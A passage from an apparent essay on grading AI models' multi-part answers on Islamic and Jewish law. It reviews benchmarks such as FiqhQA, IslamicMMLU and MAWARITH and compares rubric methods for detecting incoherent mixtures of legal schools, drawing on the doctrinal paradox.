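Contradictory reasons are the hardest to detect from the answers alone. A model that tells one person to eat the meat and another to ignore the impurity may have a separate reason for each ruling, as Rav Oshaya's objection to Shmuel suggests, so the grader has to ask for the reasons and judge them. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) examined the explanations behind 40 correct answers to inheritance questions and found that the weaker models had often reached them through bad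 reasoning. One model assumed that the dead person had children when the question mentioned none, and another cited a saying of the Prophet that does not exist. Forty cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that correct answers can hide the kind of fault that Rav Sheizvi cared about.

### When the parts are independent

Scoring each part separately is right when the parts don't have to be consistent with each other. This requires that they don't divide a total between them, that no single act depends on them all, and that no reason is accepted in one part and rejected in another. For example, al-Nabulsi's believer follows a different school for each of four acts of worship. Each act satisfies one school from beginning to end, so for al-Nabulsi any combination of individually acceptable answers is also acceptable.

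In such cases, separate marks also give more information. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, found that four models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead of the others. Likewise, a model that gets three of four independent legal questions right deserves more credit than one that gets all four wrong. But *ExpertCrowd-SWE* also caps the score of any attempt that misses an essential property, because partial credit alone would let such an attempt score well.

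A grader who worries about talfiq may overcorrect and demand that every part follow the same school. If the four schools gave four different answers about each of those four acts, this grader would reject 252 of the 256 combinations that al-Nabulsi would accept. Training on this grader's scores would teach the model that believers must follow one school for life, which few of these jurists require.

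Karo's code would fail under the same rule because it combines two authorities' leniencies about resting places on the Sabbath. The people of Nehardea, whose combined stringencies Rav Sheizvi defended, would also fail.

In most long questions, some parts are linked and others are separate. If two schools disagree on all *n* parts, and the parts form *b* separate groups that must each follow a single school, the joint set has 2ᵇ members. A model that picks a school at random for each part gives a coherent answer with probability 2ᵇ⁻ⁿ. For example, a question might have two linked parts about a marriage and three about an inheritance, so 4 of the 32 combinations are acceptable, or 12.5%. Treating all five parts as one group would wrongly reject two of those four, while treating them all as independent would wrongly accept the other 28.

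The grader therefore has to decide where one group ends and the next begins, which is again the dispute over the unit of consistency. Ibn Ziyad and Ibn Hajar disagree about only one of the four combinations of head-wiping and direction, the one Ibn Ziyad ruled on in his fatwa, because at least one school accepts each of the other three in full. Ibn Ziyad's joint set therefore has four combinations and Ibn Hajar's has three, although their item sets are the same.

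## What do current tests of AI on religious law check?

Several research groups have tested how well language models know Islamic law. Most of their questions ask for one ruling at a time, so models rarely have an opportunity to give a composite answer. When they do, the answer's score depends mainly on whether the test specifies which school of law to follow.

### Questions that name the school

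*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions about worship, marriage and divorce. Each question comes in Arabic and English and has a separate reference answer for each of the four Sunni schools, which gives 960 question-answer pairs. The rulings come from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a modern reference work that presents the schools' positions side by side. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned the rulings into questions and answers and translated these into English. People then checked the results.

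One question is about the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Shafi'is and Hanbalis say the law provides for this prayer, while Hanafis and Malikis say it was a privilege of the Prophet. The model has to give the answer of a particular school. GPT-4o then compares the model's answer with the reference answer for that school and rates it 1 (wrong), 2 (partly correct) or 3 (fully correct).

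Marking each part separately is much more informative when the question names a school. If the school has one settled ruling on each part, only one combination of answers can get full marks, and that combination is also the only one acceptable as a whole. For example, suppose a test asks for the Hanafi rulings on bleeding and on touching in two separate questions. A model that combines the Shafi'i ruling on bleeding with the Hanafi ruling on touching loses a mark on the first question, even if the grader never compares the two answers. The exception is when the school itself is divided on a point.

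A lost mark doesn't prove that the model mixed schools, though. An answer that Malikis provide for the funeral prayer may come from confusing them with Shafi'is, or from a guess. A rating of 2 is even harder to interpret, because it could go to an answer that gives one school's ruling with another school's reasons, to an incomplete answer, or sometimes to a correct answer with relevant additions. GPT-4o's own answers got a 2 in 38% of cases in English and 53% in Arabic.

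The three best of the six models gave fully correct answers at these rates:

| Model | Hanafi (English) | Hanbali (English) | Shafi'i (English) | Maliki (English) | All schools (English) | All schools (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% | 41% | 26% |
| Fanar (Arabic-focused) | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% | 37% | 28% |

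Atif and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o does best on Hanafi law because more Hanafi material is available online. They say Gemini doesn't show the same disparity, but in their figures its gap between Hanafi and Maliki answers is nearly as large. The quality of the references may also contribute, since the researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected mistakes they noticed in several entries.

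GPT-4o helped write the questions, judged the answers and came first. *IslamicMMLU* raises this circularity as a concern, and it is a reason for caution. The human checks of GPT-4o's judging are fairly reassuring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its ratings agreed with human annotators' ratings at 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, compared with 0.82 and 0.69 between the annotators themselves.

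FiqhQA also tests abstention by instructing models, on a tenth of the questions, to say "I don't know" if they have the slightest doubt. This matters for mixing because a model that can't produce the Maliki rule might give another school's rule instead of abstaining. Under this instruction, Gemini abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions and got 1% wrong, but it abstained on only 20% of the English questions and got 40% wrong. GPT-4o answered every English question and got about 45% wrong. These figures don't show how many of the wrong answers were another school's rulings.

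*IslamicMMLU* has 820 multiple-choice questions that name a school, such as one about the Maliki position on learning sorcery. OpenAI models extracted the rulings from an encyclopedia of the four schools by the Egyptian scholar al-Jaziri. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of the law questions and approved 207. Some of the wrong options are other schools' rulings, so a model that confuses schools can answer wrongly. But the model answers each question with a single letter, so it can't combine rulings in its answer.

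Another 810 questions require the model to combine several facts. For example, whether an act invalidates a prayer may depend on how a school classifies the act and on the act's role in the prayer. A model could take one of these facts from the wrong school and still be marked correct for choosing the right letter, because the score doesn't cover its reasoning.

The 26 models scored between 39.8% and 93.8% on the whole benchmark, but two-thirds of that score comes from questions about the Qur'an and reports of the Prophet's sayings and deeds. On the legal questions alone, they scored between 45.2% and 89.1%. GPT-4o scored 78.5% and Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash came first, so FiqhQA's figures for older models probably understate current models' accuracy.

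### Questions tied to one book

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions based on 38 legal texts. The texts span about 1,200 years and seven schools of law: the four standard Sunni schools and three others. A specialist in Islamic law read the texts and wrote 271 questions with answers, which the team developed into 13 types of task. The benchmark is less demanding than this range suggests, because 267 of its questions ask only whether a particular book discusses a particular concept.

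The prompt normally gives the book's title, author, period and school, so it is usually clear whose law the model should state. OpenAI's o3 model compares each answer with one reference answer and marks it correct, partly correct or wrong. It records refusals separately and notes whether an answer contains invented material. Two experts independently marked a sample of 140 answers, and their marks agreed well with each other and with o3's. Elmahjub and colleagues accept that some questions have several valid answers across schools and periods, which a single reference answer can't fully represent.

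With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 averaged 67.65% correct across the 13 tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged 30.96%. Each task counts equally in these averages, regardless of how many questions it has. The task on comparing schools has only five questions, so each one moves a model's overall score by about 1.5 percentage points, while each of the 267 questions about whether a book discusses a concept moves it by about 0.03. GPT-5 scored 2.23 points higher with worked examples than without them, but its score would have fallen without two extra correct answers about comparing schools.

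Even these questions may not test how well a model separates the four schools, because the paper's example contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, and both are Hanafi authorities. The example is still useful, since followers can also mix opinions within a school, but five questions are far too few to estimate how often models do this.

Twenty-eight other questions come closer to a multi-part ruling because they ask for a list of conditions. One asks what Abu Hanifa required for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. The reference answer has six conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included two others, that the goods must be available and that the parties must specify the place of delivery. The judge marked the answer partly correct and classified the two additions as inventions.

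If a model added a Maliki condition to Abu Hanifa's list, the judge would probably mark the answer down in the same way, but the score wouldn't show whether the extra condition came from another school or was made up. In the *salam* case, the additions may be real Hanafi conditions. Hanafi jurists generally require the goods to be available until delivery, and Abu Hanifa required the parties to name a place of delivery for goods that are costly to transport. The judge seems to have penalised these conditions because the reference omitted them.

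Elmahjub and colleagues also wrote 51 questions with false premises, 15 of which assign a book to the wrong school. One calls a famous Hanafi work a "major Maliki work" and asks what is typically Maliki about its organisation. Weaker models accepted the label and described the book's supposed Maliki features. This error confuses two schools, but it differs from combining their rulings on an act. Other questions give wrong authors or dates. Of the 51 false premises, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44.

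### Questions that accept any school

*IslamicMMLU* uses 800 questions that don't name a school to measure which school a model leans toward. One is about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option is that the marriage is valid, although the guardian may object. The other three options are that it is invalid, and they differ mainly in wording. Choosing the Shafi'i option over the Hanbali one therefore shows very little about which school a model follows.

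No option counts as wrong, so these questions don't affect the accuracy score. The benchmark measures how far a model's choices depart from 25% for each school. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school almost equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time. After a correction for testing 26 models, the paper finds a statistically significant preference only in Claude Opus 4.5. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's figure. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, its chi-squared value (a measure of departure from an even split) would be at least 47, compared with the 16.06 reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The significance tests may use fewer answers, or one of the figures may be wrong.

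An even split also doesn't mean that a model keeps to one school where it should. Suppose another question were about a marriage without witnesses at the contract. A model could choose the Hanafi option about the guardian and the Maliki option about the witnesses, and the benchmark would record one choice for each school. Together, the two answers would approve a marriage that every school considers void.

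Researchers can't use the totals to tell this model from one that follows one school on all questions about marriage and another on all questions about prayer, a combination al-Nabulsi would accept. They would have to look at each model's answers to linked questions together.

SAHM, the benchmark on finance and Islamic commercial law, gives credit for any legitimate ruling on its disputed items. If one of those items had linked parts, a composite answer could get full credit unless the rubric required the parts to agree. Mixing matters most in this format, because the same answer would lose marks if the item named a school to follow.

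### Inheritance cases

In an inheritance case, the heirs' shares have to fit together. But the best-known test, the QIAS 2025 shared task (a competition in which teams work on the same problem), let models choose from six ready-made options. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, the dataset had about 22,000 questions, including 1,000 for the final test. The questions were based on rulings from the website IslamWeb.

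Bekhouche, Sellam and colleagues (2025), in *CVPD at QIAS 2025 Shared Task*, report scores of up to 87.6% for large models and 69.87% for their own much smaller system, which ranks the options by relevance without generating reasoning. AlDahoul (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, had three models vote and placed third with 92.7%. The models voted for complete answer options, so the vote couldn't combine one model's share for the grandfather with another's share for the brother.

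In a multiple-choice test, a model can give a composite answer only if one of the options is composite. The high scores therefore don't show that a model would produce a coherent division by itself. Bouchekif and colleagues make a related objection to QIAS 2025, that picking the right option doesn't show that the model reasoned correctly. MirathQA, a benchmark built from 1,394 inheritance cases, also uses multiple-choice questions.

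The MAWARITH benchmark requires the model to write out the heirs and shares itself, so the model can mix legal opinions. Identifying the heirs, assigning their initial shares and giving the final division each count for 30% of the score. Recognising whether the shares need adjusting counts for the other 10%, and the model gets this credit only if its heirs and initial shares are all correct. This condition connects the parts in a limited way, but it affects only a tenth of the score.

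Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 90%, while none of the five open models exceeded 44%. Bouchekif and colleagues also report how often models got everything right up to each stage. Gemini averaged 94.5% on identifying heirs but got that stage completely right in 78.2% of cases. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models, averaged 69.0% and got it completely right in 24.4%. Only 11.8% of Qwen's answers were still fully correct after the initial shares. Average scores for a stage can therefore hide many flawed answers, but the errors include misread family relationships and bad arithmetic as well as any mixing of legal opinions.

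The reference answers follow the majority opinion, although the sample questions don't name a school. In one sample, a person leaves a paternal grandfather, two full brothers, five full sisters and four great-granddaughters through the male line. Abu Hanifa's rule excludes all seven siblings, so a model that applied it consistently would lose marks for wrongly excluding heirs. Some of Gemini's 77 errors of this type could be valid Hanafi rulings.

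Someone who took the grandfather's share from Abu Hanifa and the siblings' shares from the majority would also lose marks, and the shares would add up to more than the estate. The score treats both answers as departures from the majority opinion and doesn't distinguish the coherent one from the incoherent one.

The QIAS shared task moved to calculating inheritance shares in 2026. The system in *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) combines retrieved legal material with 100,000 synthetic cases and checks its output with fixed rules. Such rules can catch shares that add up to more than the whole estate. To catch a division that adds up correctly but combines rules from two schools, the system would need a record of which school each retrieved rule came from.

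### Jewish law

All of these tests cover Islamic law, so they don't show whether anyone has run comparable tests on Jewish law. The same formats would have some different problems there. Suppose a test included questions on when someone may say the afternoon and evening prayers, and counted either Rabbi Yehuda's or the Sages' ruling as correct for each. A model that gave the lenient ruling both times would get full marks, although neither authority accepts both rulings.

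Naming one authority for both prayers would fix that question. It would work less well for travel on the Sabbath, where the later law takes one leniency from Rabbi Yochanan ben Nuri and another from the Sages. A test that required the model to follow one of them throughout could check its knowledge of the Talmudic dispute, but the reference answer would not be the law people follow today. A question about current practice would need a reference answer from a later code such as Karo's.

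### How often do models mix schools?

None of the benchmarks above gives a rate for composite rulings. *IslamicMMLU* comes closest by listing "madhab confusion" as a recurring error, in which a model gives the ruling of a different school from the one named in the question. The paper gives no rate for this error, and the error concerns single answers.

| Test | Whose ruling counts | Could a model assemble an answer from two schools? | Would the score show it? |
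|---|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA (Atif and colleagues) | The named school's | Sometimes, by mixing a ruling with another school's reasons | It would probably lose marks, like any other error |
| Condition lists (Elmahjub and colleagues) | The named book's or jurist's | Yes | It would lose marks, like an invented condition |
| Questions that name a school (*IslamicMMLU*) | The named school's | Not in the answer, which is one letter | No |
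| Questions about a model's leaning (*IslamicMMLU*) | Any school's | Only across questions | No, each choice counts separately |
| QIAS 2025 (AlDahoul) | That of the one correct option | Only if an option already mixes them | The option would be wrong, without a reason |
| MAWARITH (Bouchekif and colleagues) | The majority's | Yes | It would usually lose marks, like any other departure from the majority |

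Accuracy scores can't show how often a model mixes schools. Suppose a test asks for the Maliki rulings on two linked points, and the Hanafi school disagrees on both. A model that gives the Hanafi ruling both times scores 0% without mixing schools, while a model that gives the Maliki ruling on one point and the Hanafi ruling on the other mixes them and scores 50%. A model could also score 100% on this test but choose schools at random when a user doesn't name one.

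GPT-4o's results on FiqhQA are equally ambiguous. It may do better on Hanafi questions because it knows Hanafi law better, or because it tends to give Hanafi rulings whichever school the question names. Researchers could investigate this with the existing data by comparing its wrong Maliki answers with the Hanafi reference answers to the same questions. For *IslamicMMLU*, they could count how often a model's wrong choice was another school's ruling.

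Those counts would measure confusion between schools on single points. To measure composite rulings, researchers would need to ask about linked points, such as the guardian and the witnesses in one marriage, without naming a school, and record which school each part of the answer came from. They would also need to check whether any school accepts the combined result, since not every mixture is void.

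## How can a multi-part ruling be scored as a whole?

Suppose a user asks an AI system in one message whether they may say the afternoon prayer after plag ha-mincha and whether they may say the evening prayer before night on the same day. The Sages say yes to the first and no to the second, and Rabbi Yehuda says the opposite on both. Answering yes to both questions combines the leniencies of the two positions, and answering no to both combines their stringencies.

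Item-by-item scoring gives all four answers full marks, and following some published advice on writing rubrics produces this result. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) recommends listing the acceptable answers when a criterion has several, such as the names of the 2023 Nobel laureates in physics, and splitting any criterion that joins conditions with "and". A criterion like "allows the late afternoon prayer and forbids the early evening prayer" would therefore become two, with yes and no both acceptable for each. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that the usual weighted sum assumes that criteria contribute independently, which these two don't.

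A grader could instead use one of four methods:

1. List every acceptable complete answer.
2. Keep the item sets and add a list of forbidden combinations.
3. Mark later parts in the light of earlier ones, as examiners do when they carry an error forward.
4. Ask the model to name its authority, and check every part against that authority.

Examiners and AI researchers have published rules that resemble parts of these methods. Applying them to combinations of legal opinions is an inference, as are the marks (out of 2) in this table.

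| Method | Yes/no | No/yes | Yes/yes | No/no | Yes/yes, if the congregation could not meet again after dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| List of complete answers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Forbidden combinations | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Carrying answers forward | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Named authority | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row assumes that the model names whichever of the two authorities best fits its answer, or, in the last column, a later authority who allows the exception.

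A model might also reply that the user may do either, but not both on the same day. This allows yes/no and no/yes but excludes yes/yes, so it should get full marks under every method. A careless grader could easily record it as yes/yes.

### Listing complete answers

For the prayer question, the list is {yes/no, no/yes}. This method rejects every composite answer that the experts left off the list, including those with conflicts among three or more parts that pairwise checks miss. But it also rejects good answers that nobody thought to list.

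The answer no/no shows how hard the choice can be. Someone who says the afternoon prayer before plag ha-mincha and the evening prayer after dark satisfies both authorities, so no/no is safe advice. But as a statement of law, it means no one may say either prayer between those times, and neither authority held that. An expert could reasonably list "it is safest to avoid both" and leave out an unqualified no/no.

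Yes/yes may also be defensible on grounds that the list leaves out. Under the *Arukh Ha-shulchan*'s reading of the dispute, both answers could rest on the Sages' authority alone, but a model that used this reading would get the same zero as one that didn't account for the problem at all.

The method also penalizes long answers heavily, because one mistake in ten parts loses all the marks. A grader can soften this by comparing the answer with each entry on the list and keeping the best match, which would give yes/yes 1 out of 2. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, contains a similar idea. Its prompt for writing marking schemes divides 7 points among logically independent checkpoints and has a place for "parallel solution paths (non-additive)", which presumably means that a proof can't earn points from two different paths. Treating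 each school as a solution path extends that idea to law.

How much time the expert needs depends on how the parts are linked. If two authorities disagree on ten parts and every part must follow the same authority, the expert lists only two answers, but if all ten parts are independent, the complete list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. It makes sense to divide the question into linked groups first and write a short list for each. Experts then spend most of their time deciding where the groups end, which is what Ibn Hajar and Ibn Ziyad disagreed about.

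### Forbidding particular combinations

In principle, a list of forbidden combinations can define the same joint set as a list of acceptable ones. But if nobody has considered a combination, a grader using the acceptable list rejects it, while a grader using the forbidden list accepts it. In the table, no/no gets full marks under the forbidden list because the expert forbade only yes/yes.

Forbidding combinations takes few rules when conflicts are rare. Ten independent parts need none. If all ten must follow the same one of two authorities, 18 rules are enough, because each of the nine neighbouring pairs needs two rules to forbid a change of authority. A list of acceptable complete answers would need only two entries, one for each authority.

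Examiners have a related rule about marks. In Cambridge International's *FAQs for IGCSE Mathematics 0580 0980*, a student can't earn an accuracy mark without the method mark it depends on. The two marks remain separate, but one combination of them is ruled out. It is an inference that combinations of *answers* could be ruled out in the same way.

Finding every combination that belongs on the list is hard. In one medical benchmark that Lv and colleagues used, the average rubric had about 11 criteria and 11 dependencies between them. Eleven criteria form 55 pairs and 165 triples that an expert might need to consider. Two annotators checked 180 of the recorded dependencies, from three benchmarks, and found 91.7% to be valid, but the check did not measure how many dependencies were missing. Missing dependencies matter most for this method, because an unacceptable composite answer gets full marks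 if the list omits it.

Lv and colleagues say that their scoring method does not cover mutually exclusive criteria, so it could not express the ban on yes/yes. But it could express another rule about the same question, that a criterion about repeating the Shema after dark should count only if the model allows the early evening prayer.

They also tried writing the dependencies into the criteria and adding up the marks as usual. Across the two models they trained, the average score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for their full method. A grader could do the same here, without a new scoring formula, by using a criterion such as "allows the early evening prayer only if the afternoon prayer came before plag ha-mincha". However, their test involved prerequisites rather than clashes between authorities.

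### Carrying an answer forward

Inspera's *Applying Error Carry Forward in Numerical simulation and Symbolic math questions*, a help page for exam software, explains the ordinary use of this method. In its example, each answer should be double the one before, and the correct answers are 3, 6, 12 and 24. A student who writes 3, 7, 14 and 28 gets one mark under a fixed key, but three if the marker carries the error forward, because 14 is double 7 and 28 is double 14.

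Exam boards limit this generosity. The International Baccalaureate's *Further mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme* requires students to show their working to earn such marks. The University of Glasgow tells markers to follow through minor errors but to stop at a major one, or one that significantly changes a later part.

Examiners use the method to award marks that would be lost under a fixed key, whereas a grader of legal rulings would use it to withhold marks that would be earned under the item sets. Glasgow's second limit would also have to be dropped, because the first answer is supposed to change what counts as correct in the second. For example, if the model allows the late afternoon prayer, it has followed the Sages and should forbid the early evening prayer.

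One way to score the whole ruling is to start with a list of all the accepted authorities and go through the parts in order. If at least one authority on the list gives the same answer as the model, the answer earns a mark and the grader removes the authorities who disagree. Otherwise it earns nothing and the list stays the same. Yes/yes earns a mark for the first part, because the Sages also say yes, but none for the second. The procedure also detects the three trustees' problem. Funding all three projects earns 2 out of 3, because by the third project the only trustee left is the one who proposed the first two.

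When authorities agree on one part of a ruling, the model's answer to that part doesn't show which authority it is following, but its answer to a later part may. AQA, an English exam board, has a comparable rule for marking algebra. If a student needs to write 2x³ = 6.75 and then x³ = 3.375, a correct second line also earns the mark for the first.

A more serious fault is that the order of the questions can change the score. Suppose two authorities disagree on three parts, and a model follows one on the first part and the other on the remaining two. It earns 1 out of 3, but would earn 2 out of 3 if the questions came in reverse order. Taking the best score over every order fixes this, and always gives the same score as comparing the model's answers with a list of complete answers and taking the best match.

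The method requires experts to fill in a table of each authority's answer to each part, which has 20 entries for two authorities and ten parts. Marking takes more of their time because someone has to follow the reasoning. AI judges are not yet dependable at this. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a physics solution that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4 out of 5, treating a wrong substitution as a small numerical error. The human marker gave it 1 out of 5 because the substitution had invalidated the later calculation.

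In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI markers' errors tended to be larger on questions worth more marks. One suggested reason is that the marker must assess several dependent steps at once on such questions. But the number of marks explained only about a fifth of the variation, so this is weak evidence. As a useful precaution, the judge in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) is prompted to continue the student's reasoning to understand it, but to give marks only for what the student wrote.

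### Asking the model to name its authority

With this method, a yes/yes answer loses the second mark if it names the Sages and the first if it names Rabbi Yehuda. A yes/no answer that names Rabbi Yehuda gets no marks, although the ruling itself is acceptable. The score therefore measures whether the model attributes opinions correctly as well as whether the ruling is coherent.

With this method, an unusual answer can also earn full marks if an expert accepts the authority it cites. For example, if a model answers yes/yes and cites the *Arukh Ha-shulchan*, an expert can check that claim.

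The authority has to be specific enough to check. Naming only "Hanafi" would not settle the grandfather's case, because Abu Hanifa and his two leading students disagreed about it. The authority must also be one whose rulings people may follow today. For travel on the Sabbath, that is Karo's code rather than either rabbi.

A model could pick its answers first and look for a matching authority afterwards, and the score can't show which came first. Jurists disagree about whether choosing in that order is a fault. Al-Qarafi thought it mattered whom a person was following, while Ibn Daqiq al-Id was satisfied if some school accepted the act.

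This method can take the most expert time, because the experts can't finish their work until they see which authorities the models name. Giving the model a fixed list of authorities to choose from would limit that time. But asking the model for an authority might make it more consistent, so the score would be a poor measure of the answers ordinary users receive.

### When the user needs to pray with a congregation

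In the table's last column, the user adds that their congregation says both prayers after plag ha-mincha and could not gather again after dark. Under the *Mishnah Berurah*'s exception, which OU Torah cites, yes/yes is now an acceptable ruling, and every key has to allow for it:

- The list of complete answers gains yes/yes.
- The rule against yes/yes gains an exception.
- The table for carrying answers forward gains the *Mishnah Berurah*'s ruling.
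- A model that must name an authority can name the *Mishnah Berurah*, and an expert then checks that its condition holds.

Item-by-item scoring gives a yes/yes answer full marks with or without the congregation, so it can't show whether the congregation affected the model's answer. A better test would be to ask both versions of the question and check whether the answer changes.

Small changes in the facts change the answer key. Authorities disagree about a visitor who could wait and say the evening prayer alone. There is less difficulty if the visitor said the afternoon prayer early enough and the congregation follows Rabbi Yehuda consistently. Peninei Halakha's *The Time of the Amidah According to the Chachamim and Rabbi Yehudah* advises even someone who normally waits to join the early evening prayer. It also allows parents to begin the Sabbath early in summer so small children can take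 part.

The correct answer also depends on whether the person has already acted. *The Law if one Davened Mincha and Maariv within Plag Hamincha* advises someone who has said the afternoon prayer in the disputed period to wait until nightfall for the evening prayer. But someone who has already said both in that period doesn't have to repeat the evening prayer. A grader therefore can't use the answer key for whether an act is permitted to mark an answer about whether it was valid once done.

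If the user doesn't mention a congregation, the best reply may be that they should not do both unless a congregation would otherwise lose its evening service. Two yes-or-no marks can't record this condition, so the rubric needs a separate criterion for it.

### Why a majority vote can't safely build the key

Experts have to decide what goes into any of these keys. The *doctrinal paradox*, a puzzle about courts with several judges, shows why it is risky for a benchmark designer to settle each part by majority vote. In List and Pettit's version, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (the first premise) and the defendant breached it (the second).

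| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? | Mark against the majority key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No | 2/3 |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2/3 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | 3/3 |

Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote on each question, the judges find a valid contract and a breach and still clear the defendant. If a grader used these majority verdicts as the key, each judge would lose one mark, and only the inconsistent combination of verdicts would get all three.

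Three rabbis could vote in the same pattern. Suppose the questions are whether the late afternoon prayer is allowed, whether the early evening prayer is allowed, and whether a person may say both on the same day. A rabbi who follows the Sages answers yes, no, no, and one who follows Rabbi Yehuda answers no, yes, no. A third, who allows mixing, answers yes to everything. The majority answer of yes, yes, no makes sense if it means "either but not both". But a grader who used only its first two answers as the key would give full marks to yes/yes and half marks to each of the consistent positions, the Sages' and Rabbi Yehuda's.

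List and Pettit's theorem, which extends the problem beyond majority voting, covers procedures that meet three conditions:

- The procedure works for any combination of opinions, as long as each person's opinions are complete and consistent.
- Every person counts equally.
- Every proposition gets the same treatment, so the group's verdict on it depends only on who supports it.

No such procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments that includes everything those judgments imply. In the three judges' case, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two supporters, so under the last two conditions the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them is also a contradiction, because the group would then have to hold that the defendant is liable, which implies that there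 was a contract. According to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), this theorem was the first of a long series of impossibility results.

One of several solutions List and Pettit discuss is for the group to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which would make the defendant liable. The resulting key is coherent, but it may contain a conclusion that every expert rejects. In another of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so deciding by premises means buying the device. But each employee rejects one condition, so all three oppose the purchase.

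A group can also require more than a simple majority. With three questions, any threshold above two-thirds guarantees consistency. For the three judges, this means unanimity, but they don't all agree on any question, so the answer key would be empty. Alternatively, the group can let one person decide everything, which is close to asking a model to name its authority.

A benchmark designer can avoid these problems by storing each expert's answer as a whole. The experts can still vote on which whole answers are acceptable, because that vote never combines one expert's premise with another's conclusion.

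### Labels for disputed combinations

Experts may still disagree about whether a combination belongs in the key. One solution, again an inference, is to label a combination *accepted* if every recognised position on mixing allows it, *rejected* if none does and *disputed* otherwise.

| Combination | Ibn Hajar | Ibn Ziyad | A jurist who permits talfiq without conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
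| Fasting by one school's rules and giving alms by another's | Allows | Allows | Allows | Accepted |
| Wiping the head as a Shafi'i and facing the general direction of Mecca as a Hanafi | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Disputed |
| Bleeding and touching one's wife without washing again | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Disputed |
| Giving the grandfather the whole estate and the brother half | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Rejected |

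Almost every standard example of talfiq is scored "disputed". That label is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish the second row from the third. For Islamic law, it is more informative to score each answer relative to a named position, for example as "coherent under Ibn Ziyad's rule". This requires an expert to judge each combination under each position.

The three labels work somewhat better for the prayer question. *Rabbinic-lay relations in Jewish law* reports that the Tosafists allowed people to follow either view but not to take the leniencies of both. Karo's standard code has the same rule. But the Meiri knew of authorities who would allow both prayers, and The Jewish Press' *The Early Shabbat Minyan* notes that many Jews have historically held such services. "Disputed" is therefore a fair label for yes/yes when nobody has mentioned a special need, although the standard code forbids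 it.

It is better to report a range than to give disputed answers half marks, which would make them indistinguishable from answers that were half wrong. If 70 of 100 answers are accepted, 20 are disputed and 10 are rejected, between 70% and 90% are coherent, depending on how one settles the disputes. Existing software could record these labels. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, supports criteria with unordered categories and lets users choose how to handle a judge's abstentions.

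### Linked questions in separate conversations

A user might ask about the afternoon prayer in one conversation and about the evening prayer in another. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. Both promises limit its choices in September, when it has to decide whether to cut other spending. The rule about the two paths suggests instead that answers given separately need not be consistent with each other, since two men who ask separately can both receive a favourable ruling.

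One example requires a party to stand by its own statements, while the rule about the paths concerns what each man may do. If two different users ask the two questions, nobody is acting on both answers, so there is no reason to mark either down. If the same person asks both on the same day, a grader should score the answers together, provided the system had access to the first conversation when it answered the second question.

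When the system has no such access, it can't take its earlier answers into account, but it can still state the condition each time. For example, it can say that the late afternoon prayer is allowed if the user waits until dark for the evening prayer. A grader can check each answer separately for this condition. If both answers include it, the user is warned whichever question came first.

The Scottish exam board SQA draws a similar boundary when it tells markers not to penalise a repeated error within a question, but allows a new penalty when the error recurs in another question or paper. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) argues that human examiners can separate what a student knows from how precisely the student answered one item, and that current language models can't yet replace them where context from other items matters.

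Researchers could still measure how a model behaves across conversations, as long as they don't deduct marks for it. Suppose a model allows the late afternoon prayer in half of its fresh conversations and the early evening prayer in half of another set. Pairing the conversations at random would produce approval of both prayers about a quarter of the time. If the model never allows both when the two questions are in one message, it can coordinate its answers when the questions appear together. This test is also an inference from the earlier sources, not a published benchmark.

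### Reporting two scores

Whichever method a grader chooses, it is best to report the part score and coherence separately. The part score is the proportion of parts that match their item sets. Coherence is measured only on answers whose parts are all individually acceptable, and is the proportion of those answers that are in the joint set. Without that restriction, a model that didn't know the law would appear to be mixing authorities.

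Suppose two models each answer 100 two-part questions. Model A gives an acceptable answer to every part, but only 60 of its complete answers are coherent. Model B gives acceptable answers to both parts of 70 questions, and both answers to each question follow the same authority. On the other 30, it gives an acceptable answer to only one part.

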